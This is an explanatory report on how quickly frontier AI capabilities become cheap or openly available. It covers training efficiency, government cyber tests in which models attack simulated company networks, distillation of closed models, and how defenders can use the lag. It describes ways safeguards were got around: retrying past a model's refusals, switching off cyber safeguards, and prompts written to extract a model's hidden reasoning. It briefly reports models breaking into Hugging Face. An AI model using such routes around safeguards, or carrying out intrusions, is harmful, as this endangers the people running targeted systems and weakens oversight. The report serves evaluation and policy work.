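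Still, the experiments show that at least one major advance improved efficiency more for large developers than for small ones, and there may be others. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research nonprofit Forethought, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a 2-fold advantage at every scale. Using figures from an earlier version of their paper, Forethought calculates that developers who kept up with the growth in compute gained about 21,400-fold in efficiency between 2017 and 2025, while a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP gained 155-fold.

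### Slow progress at small scale and fast catch-up

Scher and Gundlach can both be right, because they measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much better models trained with little compute have become at predicting text. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed for a given level of skill falls after a model trained with a lot of compute first reaches it. A follower who reproduces a 10²⁵ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP is still doing a large training run, and gets nearly all the benefit of scale-dependent methods. The follower is also improving on an inefficient run, since the first developer to reach a new level is usually in a hurry and doesn't know the most efficient method.

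Better data explains another part of the difference. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what people call better algorithms is better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by combining old and new model designs with old and new datasets. The oldest dataset held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would help a model learn. Most of the gain came from better data, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

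Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. The follower's total doesn't include the compute used to build the stronger model, so the saving looks bigger than it would be for a developer starting from scratch.

A small-scale case shows how much more slowly costs fall when there is no recent frontier model to catch up with. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with nanochat, a model that costs $73 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, roughly breaks down this 600-fold fall: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. The breakdown is guesswork by someone who admits to having no experience of training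 language models, but the total is solid. Over seven years, the total fall works out to about 2.5-fold a year, including the savings from cheaper hardware.

### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At the chip rental prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, the final training run would cost between $120 million and $560 million. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost $1.2 million to $5.6 million, which a small company or a rich individual could afford. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, 10²⁴ FLOP will be enough after log 100 ÷ log r years.

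| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Ho, best guess for all training, 2026 | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| Scher, median, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| Scher, weighted mean, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The dollar cost of a given capability falls a little faster than the computing it needs, because chips also get cheaper. If the computing a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, the 4.2 years in the top row become 3.2.

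The difference between one year and four matters greatly for policy, because one year is barely enough time to find and repair the software flaws that a new model exposes, and too little to stockpile vaccines. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the capability comes within a small company's budget in under five years. The table counts only the final training run, and a follower would also have to pay for staff and some failed experiments.

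The high rates can't continue for long from any one starting point. At 60-fold a year, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 10¹⁷ in five years, and anyone could train the model for less than a dollar. The fall presumably slows as the requirement reaches the scales where Gundlach and colleagues found little progress. The faster estimates are therefore a better guide to when a mid-sized company can reproduce a frontier capability than to when a hobbyist can.

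### Do smaller developers catch up in the end?

Leading developers keep advancing while followers wait for the computing requirement to fall. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to estimate how much leaders gain from compute and how much from knowledge that others lack. They collected training and test data for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then used a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, among four causes: training compute, progress shared by all developers, methods particular to the company, and factors specific to the model.

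Compute explains 80 to 90% of the performance of the top models. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last, while shared progress was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is a guess by outsiders and is some eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so the 5,000 may well be too high. Compute remained the main cause when the researchers left such guesses out.

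Company methods matter more for smaller models. The two most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft, used compute about 60 times as effectively as small developers. Luck or specialization matters nearly as much. Within a single company, a model near the top of the efficiency range used its compute 41 times as effectively as one near the bottom. Together with shared progress, companies' private methods reduced the compute needed for a modest score of 15% (after correcting for guessing) 50-fold among the major developers during the study, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The study excludes models that reason at length before answering, which now lead the field.

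Mertens and colleagues conclude that a developer without growing access to compute will probably fall behind at the frontier, and that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume. Secret methods weaken the access effect, because a follower has to rediscover them, hire someone who knows them, or do without them.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues the opposite, that the leaders' advantage will eventually stop mattering. It compares a leader whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year. The assumed growth in spending is realistic for now, since Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

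The paper models prediction error as 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7, where C is compute. The 1.7 is error that no model can remove, and the rest shrinks toward zero for both developers as their compute grows. The leader pulls ahead at first because its compute grows much faster. Once its error is close to the minimum, more compute barely lowers it, and the meek developer slowly closes the gap. With these numbers, the gap is widest a little over three years after the two start level, or about ten years after with an older estimate of how error falls with compute.

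The evidence for this so far is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use, the best has been closing in on the best model at any price. When the researchers limited models by size instead of price, the gap seemed steady or growing. They also doubt that their model applies to systems that learn by practising tasks or from text they write themselves, since these can do more than imitate human writing.

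*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares all three authors, shows that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. The gap must eventually close if the measure has a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, because both developers approach the same limit. Without a maximum, it usually lasts. The gap disappears exactly when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, and few useful measures do. Chess shows both outcomes. The strongest programs keep getting better at beating each other, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, and someone who only wants to do that doesn't need anything stronger.

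According to Fogelson and colleagues, the argument holds even with secret methods and improvements that depend on scale, as long as some progress reaches everyone. Secrecy and scale advantages lengthen the wait, which can be long anyway because the gap grows before it shrinks.

Some dangerous capabilities have a fixed threshold. Once a model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a particular pathogen, a better model adds little to the danger. Developers with small budgets will eventually be able to train models that good, whatever the leading developers have by then. For attacks on defended computer networks, however, the threshold depends on the defenders. Their strength affects how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast, and whether the attack adapts to the people trying to stop it.

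## How soon do open-weight models match the frontier on dangerous tasks?

An attacker who can't afford to train a model can still get a capable one if a company publishes its weights. Cyberattack is the dangerous skill for which researchers have most closely measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The main estimates from 2026 range from four to seven months, but the figure depends heavily on the test, and in the latest published results open-weight models had not caught up on the most severe tasks.

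### Measuring the lag

One way to measure the lag is to pick a benchmark and a series of scores on it, such as every five percentage points. The lag at each score is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model passing it. OpenAI's closed model o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, and set new highs on several benchmarks. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same scores on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

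This method only counts levels that open-weight models have already matched. If closed models reached a level in April and no open-weight model has matched it yet, that gap is left out of the average. A lag of six months therefore means that the best open-weight models today are about as good as the best closed models were six months ago. Open-weight models may not match today's best closed models six months from now.

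Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts open-weight models an average of about three months behind the frontier in general ability in October 2025. For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI puts the lag at four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. Those 8 points are about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the frontier.

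Open-weight models lag the frontier by much longer on tests that developers can't see. In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, they were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The public gap is probably smaller because their developers train on material close to the public questions.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found a similar contrast in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Some of the contrast arises because the science questions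 are now so easy for leading models that their scores barely differ. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

Private tests can also overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation there can make a model look worse than it is.

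Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The 17-benchmark analysis found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, that the lag had shrunk over two years to between four and eight months. Although that estimate relied on other people's data, AISI's later hacking tests also point to a shrinking lag.

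Even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind the frontier, the gap in ability can grow. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a model is six months behind, the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as that model can at the old rate, and 2.4 times as long at the new rate.

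### AISI's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides the most detailed evidence on a dangerous skill. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two models it thought most likely to lead other open-weight models in hacking when they were released.

The first part had 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws, attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks called for a general technical background, 25 for one to three years of security experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek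 V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part tested whether a model could combine such skills into a complete attack. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even in its day, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test.

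AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months overall. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had given six to ten months. The true lag may be slightly shorter than the new estimate, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. Refusals barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but AISI got around this by retrying a few times.

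The open-weight models were also much cheaper than the closed models they matched, at the developers' advertised prices:

| Closed model / open-weight model | One 100-million-token attempt on the network | One short task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / GLM-5.2 | about $85 / $46 | $15.17 / $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $85 / $1.19 | $12.50 / $0.28 |

At these prices, about 70 attempts on a network with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost as much as one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts partly make up for using a weaker model, provided that failed ones don't alert anyone. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

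In a separate test, CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, and its general ability to that of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. In October, however, Epoch AI found a longer lag for cyber ability than for general ability. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index but scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier, whereas Epoch had found a four-month lag for general ability.

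A jump in the hacking ability of frontier models may explain some of this. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains AISI had seen. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before then. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

### Kimi K3 and the April models

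An early indication comes from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released as an online service on July 16, 2026, with plans to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in the meantime. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models.

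It also took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, in April. The lag was therefore only about three months, measured by the first complete takeover.

A second test, ExploitBench, gave very different results. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for stages such as crashing the program or reading and changing its memory. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any instructions. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. Kimi K3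 never achieved arbitrary code execution, whereas the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

So a single model could match the frontier after three months on one measure and still not have matched it on another. The measures closest to serious damage matter most for catastrophic risk, and Kimi K3 was furthest behind on these. Averages that count the early stages of an attack make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

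The network test is also easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain, and AISI deliberately built in a route to the end. The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. In a company with a competent security team, a model that set off alarms at step 5 might never reach step 6. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access and told it to attack.

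### Closed models move on to hardened networks

Closed models soon moved much further ahead. AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The results came out on December 1, 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

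| OpenAI model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer.

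AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network again had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models have reached its Critical level for cyberattack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the earlier model, reports a weaker result. The model consistently finds and exploits serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two results may differ because the testers use "hardened" differently.

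Scores on ExploitBench have risen similarly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. In CAISI's earlier tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, though OpenAI may have set up the test differently.

AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so nobody has yet measured an open-weight lag for this capability. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could come earlier, since the older GPT-6 Astra also solved the network. It could also come much later, because the lag is based on comparisons with models from before the April jump, and Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution suggests that the hardest skills take longer to reproduce.

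### Who makes the leading open-weight models

The leading open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google have also published the weights of some models, but not their best ones.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several models from these four Chinese companies in the second half of 2025 and early 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10²⁴, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models took 4.8 × 10²⁴ and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴. At the chip rents and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, each run would cost between $5 million and $33 million. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times as much as for Kimi K2.5. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it on Epoch AI's general index. Distillation may account for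 some of the difference in compute.

A medium-sized business could pay for a run like that, but the companies that succeed at it are much larger than the cost of their final training runs would suggest. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019. Its market value was $7 billion when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, less than half the $216 million that Denain and Wu found it had spent on research compute in roughly a year. A company can spend that much more than it earns only if investors expect it to become very large.

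Z.ai is still small next to the American leaders. Anthropic spent more than forty times that $216 million on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. So a company can reproduce a frontier model within a year on a smaller budget than the leaders have, but so far this has taken hundreds of millions of dollars and an experienced research team. A firm the size of T2 Laboratories could not do that, though it could download and run the finished model.

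What a few companies decide to publish therefore partly determines how long dangerous capabilities stay out of general reach. Alibaba, for example, offers some of its stronger Qwen models only as an online service. If the others did the same, the lag for people who need the weights would grow even if Chinese developers fell no further behind the frontier.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. When it announced the model, it said the hacking skills were so strong that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and that only selected security partners would get access in the meantime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, and ranked third behind them among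 the models Z.ai tried on ExploitBench. These results suggest that open-weight models had almost caught up with the frontier, but Epoch AI's cyber index still put the lag at six to seven months. The difference is a good reason to distrust any estimate based on one or two public benchmarks.

Z.ai presented the model as a way to help defenders. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered free scans to people who maintain open-source software. It also acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how anyone changed or used them. By October, GLM-5.3 was open-weight. A two-week delay gives a developer time for some final tests but adds very little to a lag of months.

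### What defenders can do with a few months

Optimists see the lag between frontier and open-weight models as useful warning time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues that any given AI capability gets cheaper to achieve over time. Governments can follow the most advanced systems by watching the few developers with enormous computing clusters. But to keep a particular capability away from terrorists, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, they have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a big enough plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in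 the soil.

Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to strengthen defences. For cyberattacks, they could help infrastructure operators improve their security, build the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Toner also supports limited delays to the spread of new capabilities, to lengthen the buffer. The argument covers misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that society could adapt in this way to AI systems that escape human control.

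Software makers have used the time well so far, issuing fixes at record rates in the months after a five-country intelligence alliance that includes the US and UK warned about AI hacking in June 2026. By late September, experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). That autumn, the maintainers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

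A security fix protects only the people who install it, and many organizations take far longer than six months to do that. The NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI argues that hospitals can't adapt in a week as ransomware gangs can. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

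On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if software makers had used the buffer but many of their customers had not. The rise isn't evidence that open-weight models have made catastrophic attacks possible.

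Defenders also need to be able to use the better models while those models are ahead, and sometimes they can't. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards stopped American frontier models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated and that companies should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. The case shows that open weights can help a victim when closed models refuse, but a developer could solve the same problem by giving trusted defenders special access.

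Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or the defences too difficult to build, especially if several new threats arrive at once. A lag of four to seven months is enough time to patch a browser, but probably not to replace the equipment in a hospital or a power station. Closed models are advancing so quickly that operators may still be working on one threat when the next arrives.

Biology may be the worst case, because many defences are slow and the lag is the least well measured. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but it checked how willing the model was to answer and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported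 that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. If open-weight models are up to ten months behind in biology, as they are on private tests of general ability, they would have reached the same level by about the end of 2025.

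## Can a smaller developer copy a frontier model by training on its answers?

The Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models use far less training compute than the American leaders. American officials mostly attribute this to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Large developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A rival can use it to reproduce a capability without repeating all the work behind it. Distillation probably cuts the compute a rival needs several-fold, but the rival still has to start from a well-trained model and do a lot of further training.

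### How a student learns from a teacher

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software uses those probabilities to pick one. In the classic form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a student model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The fever was caused by" and the teacher gives "malaria" a probability of 0.6, "influenza" 0.3 and "typhoid" 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ p(v) log q(v), where p(v) and q(v) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token v. This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. From this one example, the student learns that malaria is the most likely cause, influenza is half as likely and typhoid is possible.

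A customer of a closed model sees only the word the model picked. If that word is "influenza", the formula reduces to −log q(influenza), the same formula used to train on any other text. Over many answers the student still moves toward the teacher's probabilities, but it learns less from each answer than it would from seeing those probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed services don't reveal enough for the classic form of distillation. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what followers train on.

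Leading models write out long reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is often more useful to a copier than the final answer. Closed developers usually hide it, partly to make copying harder. Developers trying to copy these models have looked for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its Claude models to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

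Training on a frontier model's answers is cheap because the model's developer has already paid to find them. During reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard problem many times before it succeeds. The developer pays for every attempt and for the experiments that showed how to set up the training, while a customer pays for just one good solution. Without a model to learn from, a smaller developer could hire human experts to write solutions, as American developers do on a large scale. Beren Millidge says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that his company, Zyphra, prefers to distill from models because it is vastly cheaper.

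### The price of a million answers

Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) on these answers takes about 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁹ = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 11,000 times less compute than a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training on the answers would cost between $1,100 and $5,100 at the chip rental prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume.

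Buying the answers costs more than training on them. Kimi K3's list price in July 2026 was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Amplifying. At that price, the answers would cost $75,000, and the questions would add $1,500 if each had 500 tokens. Buying the answers and training on them would cost about $80,000 in total, which a firm as small as T2 Laboratories could have afforded.

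This leaves out most of the expense, above all the student's own pretraining, which a few billion tokens of answers can't replace. Pretraining the student on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text would take 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3,000 times as much as the copying, and cost between $3 million and $15 million. The developer also needs good questions, which Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* are often the hardest part to get. It must also pay for staff, failed attempts and further training.

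A small developer can avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from someone else's open-weight model. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The case appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

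### How much of the teacher's ability survives

DeepSeek's R1 offers a rare chance to compare a teacher with its students. Training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, gave the following scores, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
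|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on the easier mathematics test but little of it on the harder one. Its science score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. A developer who looked only at the MATH column would greatly overestimate the copies' ability.

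Epoch AI tried to judge whether such copying could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. The savings look enormous on single benchmarks but shrink when the student model has to keep a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on how much distillation helped. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. However, GPT-5-mini does worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

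Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Followers can also invent better methods or copy the leaders' ideas, but leaders have more compute for experiments and can copy followers' ideas in return. Distillation saves more for someone who wants only a narrow skill, which is all that many dangerous uses would need.

### The alleged campaigns

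Anthropic published the most specific figures in February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

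Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their models meaningfully, and considers DeepSeek's share negligible. 400 billion tokens would cost only $6 million at Kimi K3's output price. Training the 30-billion-parameter student on all 400 billion would take 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had accused. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure excludes the cost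 of the copied data. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The advisory gives few quantities to support its claim about the core of the strategy, and some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but not for the original R1, which came out in January 2025 and made the company famous.

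In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, the time between the two releases (quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That gap rules out Fable 5 as a source for most of Kimi K3's training, but not for a late round of fine-tuning, since the training step in the worked example would take 1,000 chips less than two hours. But a developer also has to collect and filter the answers and then do much more training. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

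*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that Kimi K3 was a copy and credited an original design. It also gives Moonshot's figure of a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2, and reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized the model's release, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Two months later, OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Kratsios has also said that Moonshot used advanced chips, some of them in Thailand, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. If so, Moonshot had more compute than outsiders assumed, and less of K3's performance needs to be explained by distillation.

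China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations and said that many American companies distill Chinese models (translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in private talks in July. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

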